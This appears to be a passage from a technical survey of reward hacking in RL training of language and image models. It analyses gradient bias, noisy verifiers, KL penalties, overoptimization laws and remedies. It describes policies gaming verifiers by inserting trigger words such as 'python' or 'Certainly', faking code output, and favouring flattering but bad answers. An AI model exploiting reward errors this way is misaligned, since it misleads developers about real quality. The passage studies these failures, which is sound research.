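The unpenalised runs in that table exploited their proxies without using a reward's derivative. But training on scores alone does avoid errors that exist only in the slopes. Suppose a policy outputs x = θ + σu, where u is a standard normal random number. Averaging the rippled proxy over this spread multiplies the ripple by exp(−σ²/(2ε⁴)). With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.001, the factor is e⁻⁵⁰, so the ripple almost vanishes from the average gradient.

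If the policy is equally random, backpropagation gives the same average gradient, because both methods then estimate the slope of the same averaged score. The methods differ in how noisy their samples are. With σ = 0.1, the ripple typically adds an error of about 70 to each pathwise sample, but only about 0.1 to each score-based sample if the program first subtracts the score at θ. A deterministic actor has no random spread to average out the errors in its critic's slopes.

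Averaging does not help when the scores are wrong over a wide region. In the earlier worked example, where the proxy's optimum is at 1 and the evaluator's at 0, the random spread changes every average score by the same amount, so training on scores alone also ends at 1.

Image reward models make errors of this kind too. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro by reinforcement learning on several rewards. An HPS reward led to oversaturated colours, and rewards for matching the prompt led to simpler scenes. Under every reward, the images contained structural faults such as duplicated limbs or a human body merged with a bear's head.

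They then used the reward models to score 202 pairs of images, each with one faulty and one faultless image. HPS gave the faultless image the higher score in 108 pairs, little better than chance. ImageReward did so in 133 and the aesthetic predictor in only 84. GARDO relies on these last two models to detect untrustworthy scores, so it may miss many faults of this kind.

Backpropagation may still make exploitation worse. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) states that it does, and Hong and colleagues cite an earlier hypothesis that direct access to the reward's gradient makes exploits easier to find. This is plausible because a pathwise gradient points toward a sharp flaw that random sampling might take a long time to find. However, none of these image studies compares the damage from the two kinds of gradient at the same proxy score.

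Hong and colleagues corrected the scores for structural faults. They used about 200 labelled images to tune the instructions for a vision-language model that detects such faults, and it ranked the faultless image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding this detector to the HPS reward raised the trained generator's realism rating from 0.45 to 0.58, while its aesthetic rating fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

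## How reward errors bias the policy gradient

Training on scores alone avoids errors that exist only in a proxy's gradients, but errors in the scores still bias the policy gradient. The harm they do depends less on how common they are than on whether the policy can learn to trigger them.

### A formula for the bias

The score-function gradient of the evaluator's reward is E[r(y) ∇log π_θ(y)]. Training uses the proxy's score r̂(y) in place of r(y), so the gradient bias is

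∇Ĵ(θ) − ∇J(θ) = E[ e(y) ∇log π_θ(y) ], with e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y)

where e(y) is the proxy's score error on the response y. A constant error cancels. The average of ∇log π_θ(y) equals the sum of ∇π_θ(y) over all responses, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. A proxy can therefore overrate every response to a prompt by 50 points without biasing the gradient, and we can subtract the average error ē:

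bias = E[ (e(y) − ē) ∇log π_θ(y) ]

The bias in the policy gradient is the covariance between the reward error and the gradient of the answer's log-probability, so an error biases the gradient only if it is correlated with something the policy can change. Suppose a judge wrongly adds 0.2 to the reward of every answer with bullet points, and one parameter z sets the probability of bullet points to b = σ(z). The bias in the gradient for z is 0.2 × b(1 − b), which is 0.05 when b is 0.5 and zero when the policy always or never uses bullet points.

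Random score errors that average to zero add noise to the gradient but do not bias it. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves this for policies that train on simulated experience.

If no score is off by more than ε, the bias is at most ε times the average length of ∇log π_θ(y). In the earlier ripple example, with ε = 0.01 and a random spread of σ = 0.1, that average is about 8. The bias is therefore at most 0.08, even though the proxy's slope can be off by 100. This bound does not shrink as the policy approaches the evaluator's optimum, so it allows an additive bias. It also depends on the largest score error, which can be large even when average accuracy is high.

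### Pass/fail rewards with fixed error rates

Many training runs use a *verifier*, a proxy that only accepts or rejects. Let p be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, which is also the evaluator's average reward. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Its average reward is then

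TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

If the two rates stay fixed, the constant FPR drops out of the gradient, and the proxy's gradient is exactly J = TPR − FPR times the evaluator's. This J is Youden's index, a measure of how well a test separates two groups. (It is unrelated to the evaluator's reward J(θ).)

With a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.9 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.3, J = TPR − FPR = 0.6. The gradient points in the right direction but has 60% of the correct length, so with small steps, training follows the same path as it would with error-free rewards but takes about 1.7 times as many updates. The bias shrinks in proportion to the true gradient, so it creates no error floor. If J is 0, there is no signal, and if J is negative, training makes the policy worse.

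Error rates can also differ between prompts. Training then gives more weight to prompts where the verifier is more accurate. On prompts where J is negative, it rewards wrong answers, even if the average J is positive.

GRPO changes the speed further because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. With an exact verifier, this deviation shrinks as the share of correct answers nears 100%, which enlarges the updates, but a noisy verifier's errors keep the deviation large. For large groups and the error rates above, training with the noisy verifier progresses 61% as fast as with an exact one when half the answers are correct, but only 19% as fast when 99% are correct.

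### Random errors and the threshold at J = 0

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the dynamics of GRPO with random verifier errors. In their model, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero if J is positive, stays constant if J is zero, and grows towards one if J is negative. As long as J is positive, noise changes the speed of learning but not the outcome. The policy must sometimes produce a correct answer at the start, or there is nothing to reinforce.

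Researchers tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems. A program checked each answer with unit tests, then flipped the verdict at random with set probabilities. For each setting of these probabilities, they did five runs of 1,410 updates, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

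| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results change direction around J = 0, as predicted. Training stopped after two passes through the data, too early to show whether all runs with a positive J would end at the same accuracy, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open. They suggest that the collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe because failing models may write answers that exceed the length limit and automatically receive a zero, which lowers J further.

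The two rows with J = 0.3 show that accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting correct ones. This is helped explained by GRPO dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. When few answers are correct, rewards vary more with a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers than with one that rejects 70% of correct answers, so GRPO makes smaller updates. At 12.8% accuracy, learning should be about 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives if groups are large, and about 1.25 times as fast with groups of eight.

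A KL penalty makes the final accuracy depend on J as well. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a correct answer by e^(J/β). If 10% of answers are correct at the start and β is 0.2, accuracy levels off at 94% when J = 1 and at 69% when J = 0.6, however long training continues.

The October 2026 review *Checking the Checkers* covers 58 studies of verifier errors and finds that random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which lowers J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% without flips. When they flipped the rewards for 50% of the questions, which makes J zero, the model did not learn.

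Other results fit less well. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, although J was 0.4. Random rewards, for which J is zero, contain no information about correctness, yet they raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards did not produce similar gains in the Llama and OLMo2 models. Proposed explanations for the Qwen gain include earlier training on the test problems, and a GRPO rule that limits the size of updates and may amplify the model's existing behavior. The review also warns that 44 of its 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

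### A rare trick that the verifier always accepts

So far the error rates have been fixed. Now suppose 0.1% of the policy's answers use a trick, such as a phrase that makes the verifier accept any answer. Another 50% are correct and 49.9% are wrong in ordinary ways, and the verifier accepts each of these two groups at the same rate as before.

| Kind of answer | Share at the start | Proxy's average reward | Evaluator's reward |
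|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 0.9 | 1 |
| Ordinary wrong | 49.9% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Trick | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0 |

A policy that is always correct gets an average reward of 0.9 from the proxy, while one that always uses the trick gets 1.0. The policy that maximizes the proxy reward therefore always uses the trick, and the evaluator gives it a reward of zero.

A developer who measured J before training would not notice the trick, which raises the FPR from 0.3 to 0.3014 and lowers J from 0.6 to 0.5986. With 1,000 hand-checked answers, J has a sampling error of about 0.02, more than ten times the change.

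But J falls from 0.6 as training removes ordinary wrong answers, because tricks make up a growing share of those that remain. Once tricks exceed 86% of wrong answers, the FPR is above 0.9 and J is negative. In a simple model where each kind of answer grows or shrinks in proportion to its advantage over the average, the evaluator's reward also peaks at this point and then falls. Rad and colleagues' threshold still gives the direction of learning at each moment, but J measured at the start can't predict where training ends.

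*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes two types of error. *Random* errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, so the policy can't change the error rates by changing how it answers. *Systematic* errors depend on some other property of the prompt or answer, such as a keyword, and the policy may learn to trigger or avoid them. To rule out the outcome in the table, the verifier must accept correct answers more often than every kind of wrong answer the policy can produce, which a positive average J does not guarantee.

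If the verifier accepted the trick only half the time, the trick's average reward would be 0.5 and training would eventually remove it. A KL penalty can also keep a trick rare even when the verifier always accepts it. The best policy uses the trick in 1.5% of its answers with β = 0.05, 23% with β = 0.02, and 98% with β = 0.01.

Short training can also limit the effect of score errors. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simple type of policy that errors on responses that start out sufficiently improbable hardly affect training for a limited time. But the maximum starting probability for which their proof holds shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the result offers no protection in the long run.

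### What happens when the policy can trigger errors

Egashira and colleagues tested this by building errors into an otherwise exact verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals (for example, 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756) for 500 updates with a variant of GRPO. The table shows the trained models' first-attempt accuracy in percent.

| Verifier's error | Qwen | OLMo |
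|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects any answer with a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

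The keyword "python" made both models unable to do the task, while the random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points and OLMo's by at most 13.5. Egashira and colleagues point out that collapse can occur even when the false positive rate starts very low.

The two keywords had different effects because the model learned a different habit with each. With "Certainly", it added the word at the beginning and mostly continued to reason correctly. With "python", it wrote something like Python code and then made up the output. In both cases the verifier came to accept almost every answer. When all answers in a group have the same reward, GRPO's gradient is zero, so training stalls even though the evaluator's gradient is not zero.

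Egashira and colleagues measured such habits by averaging the advantage, under the exact verifier, of all answers that contain a trigger. A negative average means that answers with the trigger are worse than average. They then trained OLMo with dozens of three-word triggers. Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers at the start, and rewarding it produced a model that repeated the prompt and was right 2% of the time. "Let me verify" had a similar negative value but appeared in only 5.9% of answers. The model stopped using it and reached 89% accuracy.

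When the "python" trigger worked only 50% of the time, training was almost as good as with the exact verifier. At 80%, Qwen's accuracy first fell, then began to recover after about 100 updates. This fits the comparison of average rewards, since a trigger that works 80% of the time earns 0.8 on average, which is more than most early answers earn but less than a correct one does.

The initial error rate can also be misleadingly bad. In one test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. At first it accepted almost nothing, so J was close to zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repeated English words that fooled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. A policy can learn to avoid false negatives without giving up correct answers, so systematic false negatives usually delay training rather than ruin it. (An exception is a verifier that rejects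 everything on some topic, where there is nothing to learn from.)

These triggers were artificial, but *Checking the Checkers* describes similar failures with real verifiers. One language-model judge tended to accept any answer that started like a chain of reasoning. After training against this judge, the policy produced just "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of its outputs. With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty answers.

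### False positives in real test suites

A verifier can make systematic errors without the policy learning to exploit them. Zhang tested this in July 2026 in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a preregistered experiment whose main hypotheses and criteria were fixed before the data existed. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a public benchmark. In one arm, the reward came from the benchmark's original tests, about three per task. In the other, it came from about 105 extra tests per task, which catch many wrong programs that the original tests accept. Each arm had five runs of 400 updates.

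The original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward. On new tasks scored with the extra tests, the two arms differed by 0.20 points. The upper confidence bound was 0.75 points, below the preregistered limit of 1.5 for a harmless difference. At this scale, the weak tests inflated the training score but had little effect on what the model learned.

Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that 47.57% were definitely wrong, so the false positives were not just mistakes in the extra tests. The share of rewarded answers that passed only the original tests stayed about the same during training, at 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. It did not grow in runs of 800 updates on two other models either, although the check for growth in one of them would probably have missed an increase of about four points.

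A wrong program that passes earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct one, so training does not favour either when both appear in a group. The trick in the earlier example became more common because the verifier rejected 10% of correct answers but never the trick. Training can still favour wrong programs when they are the only ones in a group that pass, as happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program. Even so, Zhang found no common exploit. On the task with the largest persistent problem, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake, so training mostly kept existing errors instead of teaching new ones.

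The models were small and the runs short, so a stronger policy might still find something to exploit. But the weak spots were easy to locate before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among rewarded programs during training.

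### Reward variance and the speed of training

A proxy that ranks every response correctly can still train a policy very slowly. The gradient is a covariance between the reward and ∇log π_θ(y), so it is small if the policy's likely responses all have nearly the same reward. In the following example, the policy generates each of three responses with probability 1/3.

| Response | Evaluator | Proxy A | Proxy B |
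|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Poor | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Good | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |

Proxy A ranks all three pairs correctly, and Proxy B gets one wrong. If each response has its own parameter, the slope for the good response is its probability times its advantage over the average reward. The slope is 0.0033 with A and 0.211 with B, about 63 times as much. Both proxies eventually lead to the good response, because B misranks only the other two responses.

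Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the training time needed to raise the evaluator's reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the proxy's rewards over the starting policy's responses. If V is a thousand times smaller, this lower limit is ten times higher.

The developer could raise the variance of A's rewards by multiplying them by 63, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on the same scale in their experiments. Low variance is still a problem after this rescaling if a model's scores differ mainly between responses that the policy rarely writes.

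The language model Pythia-2.8B was trained with a larger reward model, ArmoRM, as the evaluator. Five proxy reward models learned from ArmoRM's preferences on different mixtures of responses. A sixth kept all of ArmoRM's rankings but reduced the differences between its scores. On pairs of the policy's own responses, the sixth proxy had an accuracy of 100% and a score variance of 0.111, while the other five had accuracies of 58.7% to 66.0% and variances of 0.314 to 0.630.

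The perfectly accurate proxy raised the evaluator's reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the increase correlated at 0.834 with variance and −0.283 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the unusual sixth proxy. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.940. For roughly the first two passes, training on one proxy worked better than training on ArmoRM itself, whose variance was 0.256.

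But high variance only helps if the proxy is accurate. Razin and colleagues also tested four public reward models on several starting policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in proxy reward, but the evaluator's reward did not rise correspondingly because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate. In the Pythia runs, too, the evaluator's reward levelled off sooner with a proxy than with ArmoRM, and could start to fall. A developer who compares proxies after a short run may therefore choose the fastest one even if it leads to a worse policy.

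Some reward errors can speed up progress towards the evaluator's optimum. Suppose 69% of a policy's answers are wrong, 30% are half right and 1% are fully right, with evaluator rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.16. If each kind of answer has its own parameter, the slope of the average reward is 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102 for half-right answers and 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 for fully right ones, so training on the evaluator's exact rewards pushes about 12 times harder towards half-right answers. A proxy that scores half-right answers 0 is less accurate, but under it only fully right answers have a positive slope.

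Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre answers can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. They also show that partial credit can hurt when the starting policy is much more likely to give partly correct answers than fully correct ones. They design accuracy measures that weight a proxy's ranking mistakes by how much each would harm the policy in training. These measures usually predict the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

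## Where continued training against a proxy reward leads

Training on a proxy reward can begin with very little gradient bias and end with more bias than useful signal. A proxy's error on a response affects the gradient only if the policy sometimes produces that response. Training makes responses that the proxy overrates more common, so they increasingly influence later gradients.

Suppose a policy gives three kinds of answer:

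| Kind of answer | Share at the start | Proxy's reward | Evaluator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Flattering but bad | 0.1% | 2 | −1 |

On the starting policy's answers, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.95. If each kind of answer has its own parameter, the gradient bias is 3% as long as the evaluator's gradient. Now suppose training with the same proxy has raised the share of good answers to 39% and of flattering ones to 58%. The correlation is then −0.91, the bias is 1.5 times as long as the evaluator's gradient, and following the proxy's gradient lowers the evaluator's reward.

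This violates the convergence theorems' assumption that a single small bound on the bias holds throughout training. Measured at the start, both m and ζ would be near zero. Constants large enough for the whole run exist here, but they give an error floor of at least 1.125 on the evaluator's squared gradient. That squared gradient never exceeds 0.5, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

### Why a proxy gets worse as the policy changes

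The policy gradient can stay wrong however much data the developer collects at the start. Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons between the starting policy's responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that even unlimited comparisons of this kind only produce the reward model that fits those responses best. Unless the reward model can represent human preferences exactly, a different one will usually fit the later policy's responses better.

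Ackermann and colleagues' remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write than the starting policy was. If the current policy is ten times as likely as the starting policy to write each of two responses, that pair counts 100 times as much. This needs no new labels, but the bound on the reward model's error grows with the largest weight. They do not claim that the policy will reach the optimum.

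Collecting new responses is also risky because the policy then influences what the reward model learns. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) calls the bias in the policy gradient the "hacking gradient" and describes how repeated retraining on the policy's outputs can reinforce it.

Errors can also feed their own growth when the proxy is a pass/fail verifier. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They prove that q grows when the sum of two terms is positive:

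- The first term measures whether parameter changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. It can be positive or negative.
- The second is q times the squared distance between the directions that make accepted errors and correct answers more likely. It is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same.

If correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers each have their own parameter, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q. Accepted errors then gain on correct answers only when they already make up more than half of accepted answers. In a real network, the three kinds of answer share parameters, so accepted errors can start to gain when they make up a much smaller fraction. The directions also change during training, so the growth may stop.

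### The best policy under a KL penalty

Suppose training maximises the average proxy reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy. (Earlier sections called this penalty strength β.) The best possible policy is

π_λ(y) = π_start(y) exp(r̂(y)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute the formula into the objective, which becomes λ log Z minus λ times the KL divergence of the policy from π_λ. That divergence is zero when the policy equals π_λ and positive otherwise.

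Each extra point of proxy reward multiplies a response's probability, relative to the others, by e^(1/λ). The factor is 2.7 at λ = 1 and 148 at λ = 0.2. Applied to the three kinds of answer, the formula gives:

| λ | Ordinary | Good | Flattering | Proxy's reward | Evaluator's reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 76.3% | 23.1% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
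| 0.5 | 53.1% | 43.7% | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 9.6% | 58.5% | 31.9% | 1.22 | 0.27 | 2.66 |
| 0.2 | 2.4% | 39.3% | 58.3% | 1.56 | −0.19 | 4.17 |

The evaluator's reward peaks at 0.49, near λ = 0.35. Before that, weakening the penalty mostly replaces ordinary answers with good ones, which start out 100 times as common as flattering ones. But the formula multiplies the weight of flattering answers by the square of the factor it applies to good ones, so flattering answers eventually become the most common.

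As 1/λ increases, the evaluator's reward changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy's reward on the current policy's answers. It peaks when this covariance reaches zero. A developer who sees only the proxy's reward and the KL divergence can't locate the peak, because both keep rising.

Training without a KL penalty can produce the same policies. If the probability of each kind of answer grows or shrinks in proportion to its advantage over the average proxy reward, then the policy after training for time t is exactly the one in the formula with λ = 1/t. In this simple model, stopping early therefore has the same effect as adding a KL penalty.

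### The first overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such a rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They kept 10% of these for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The main policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model.

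They optimised the proxy's score in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was *best-of-n*, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's parameters. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the evaluator's gain followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

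The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the highest gain. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd.

Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6, then tested it at n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10, where it still held. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

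Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the evaluator's reward peaked higher. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one, but its reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

α and β may reflect different kinds of error. If a proxy's score is the evaluator's reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, choosing a response whose proxy score is 2 points higher gains 1 point of evaluator reward on average. Such noise reduces the gain but never makes the evaluator's reward fall. Gao and colleagues think it lowers α, and they attribute the eventual fall, and most of β, to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn from short answers that longer is better and keep rewarding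 length after it has stopped helping.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other. Gao and colleagues also warned that their laws might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their models could not do.

### How much data a KL budget needs

The 2022 curves gave no clear rule for how the best result depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that, with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K).

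They derive this from a simple selection problem. Each possible response has an evaluator reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy chooses without any information about the rewards. A policy that uses the comparisons can then gain at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof combines two limits.

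1. **The KL limit.** For any quantity X, the average of X under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^X under the old one. Let X be t times the response's reward above the mean, for some positive t. Under the old policy the reward is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. The best choice, t = √(2K)/σ, gives σ√(2K).
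2. **The data limit.** M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other responses, whose expected reward is therefore just the mean. So the policy can do no better than choose the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt. The same kind of calculation limits the expected gain from that choice to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

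More data raises the data limit very slowly. For σ = 1, the limit is 3.9 when pM is 1,000 and 5.4 when pM is a million. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising the KL budget by only about log 10, or 2.3.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the evaluator. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest evaluator reward that best-of-n could reach with n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The fits for √(log M) and log M are too close to tell apart in that case, but with the larger proxies and error-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better.

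Applying the KL formula to the sampled responses gave similar results. But they did not train any policies by gradient descent, so the law still needs testing on policies trained that way. The theory also gives only a ceiling on the gain. Their proof that a proxy can come close to this ceiling uses the best possible estimate of each reward given the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy never makes the true reward fall, so the falls that Gao and colleagues saw require a proxy with worse errors.

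### Proxy errors and ensembles

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) compares the best policy for an inaccurate proxy with the best policy for the evaluator at the same λ. The probabilities that the two policies give each response differ by a factor of exp(error/λ), apart from rescaling. In the three-answer example, the proxy overrates flattering answers by 3 points, which multiplies their relative weight by about 20 at λ = 1 and by about 3.3 million at λ = 0.2.

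A common defence is an *ensemble*, which averages several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the number n of independently trained reward models grows, the policy's expected evaluator reward approaches that of the evaluator's own best policy, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The proof assumes that the models' errors on every response average to zero. If the errors on flattering answers are independent and typically 3 points in either direction, averaging 100 models reduces the typical error to 0.3. But if all 100 models overrate flattery by 3 points, the average does too. Models trained on similar data can easily share such biases, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave to future work.

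Combining different kinds of reward can also help, because a shortcut that raises one may lower another. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, adding a reward for human preferences to one for matching the prompt's objects lessened the problem of missing backgrounds and delayed the exploitation. Shortcuts could still become dominant with long enough training, and the paper recommends early stopping.

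The KL formula also describes an ideal that reinforcement learning may not reach. In tests on summarisation and safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the highest possible reward at each KL divergence. GRPO and another common reinforcement-learning method, PPO, stayed well below it.

### Rewarding the means instead of the end

Even a small error in the proxy can lead to the worst possible policy in a task with several steps. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example with three states. In the common state, the reward is 0 and the system usually has to wait a long time before it can leave. It then reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on. Moving on leads to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns the system to the common state.

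Suppose the goal is worth 20, each step in the intermediate state is worth −1, and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. A system that always moves on earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or 0.19 per step. Now suppose the proxy assigns the intermediate state 1 instead, because people rightly see it as progress. Under the proxy, the full cycle earns 21 every 102 steps, or 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The policy that maximizes the proxy therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

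Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends leads to this result if the goal is valuable enough and leaving the common state takes long enough. The confusion can come from ordinary human choices. A person who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. Standard reward learning treats the choice as evidence about immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues show that if people compare single steps partly by where those steps lead, the reward model can learn the long-term value of each state instead of its reward, even with unlimited data.

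The theorem applies only to this example. They expect similar failures where the system can rarely return to highly rewarding states but can easily stay in states that are useful only for reaching them.

### KL penalties mostly delay exploitation

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move but does not make the proxy more accurate. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the evaluator's score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the score level off earlier, much like stopping training early. They cautioned that the result might be sensitive to training settings.

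Later experiments found much the same. In *Explicit Critic Guidance*, image generators trained with a penalty gained reward more slowly, but their images showed similar exploitation to those from generators trained without one at similar rewards. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested four penalty strengths between 0.001 and 0.1 against a language-model judge and reported similar reward hacking at all four.

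A delay may be enough if the developer stops training in time. But choosing when to stop, or how strong to make the penalty, usually requires the evaluator. In the three-answer example, λ = 0.35 is a good choice and λ = 0.2 is worse than no training, yet the proxy's reward is higher at 0.2.

Using the penalty also assumes that staying near the starting policy is desirable. A pass/fail verifier gives correct answers and accepted errors the same proxy reward, so the KL formula multiplies their probabilities equally. The ratio between them on each prompt therefore stays at its starting value for any λ. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty made errors a smaller share of accepted answers. A penalty of strength 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

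### Avoiding steep rewards

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) restrain the policy by subtracting a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the training objective. The policy can still move far from where it started, but training favours parameter regions where small changes hardly affect the proxy's reward.

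The idea resembles the flattening that Kim and Sim applied to image rewards. It assumes that similar responses deserve similar rewards. Suppose the true rewards of two nearly identical responses differ by at most 0.1, so people should prefer the better one at most 52% of the time. If the proxy's scores differ by 3, they imply a 95% preference for the higher-scoring one, which must be wrong. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the proxy is inaccurate for a policy whose outputs often include such pairs, and that flat optima make such pairs rarer. The second proof covers policies with continuous, normally distributed outputs, not language models.

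The program computes the gradient, takes a small trial step along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. It uses the difference between the two gradients to find parameter changes that make the gradient smaller. In one set of runs, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

The table shows some of the results, in percent. The AlpacaFarm score is how often GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer on a set of general instructions. The same model supplied the preference data for the proxy. The GSM8K score is accuracy on a set of mathematics word problems.

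| Restraint | AlpacaFarm, 3B policy | GSM8K with rule-based reward, 1.5B policy | GSM8K with language-model judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 72.9 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 52.8 | 72.4 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2 | 75.7 | 67.8 |

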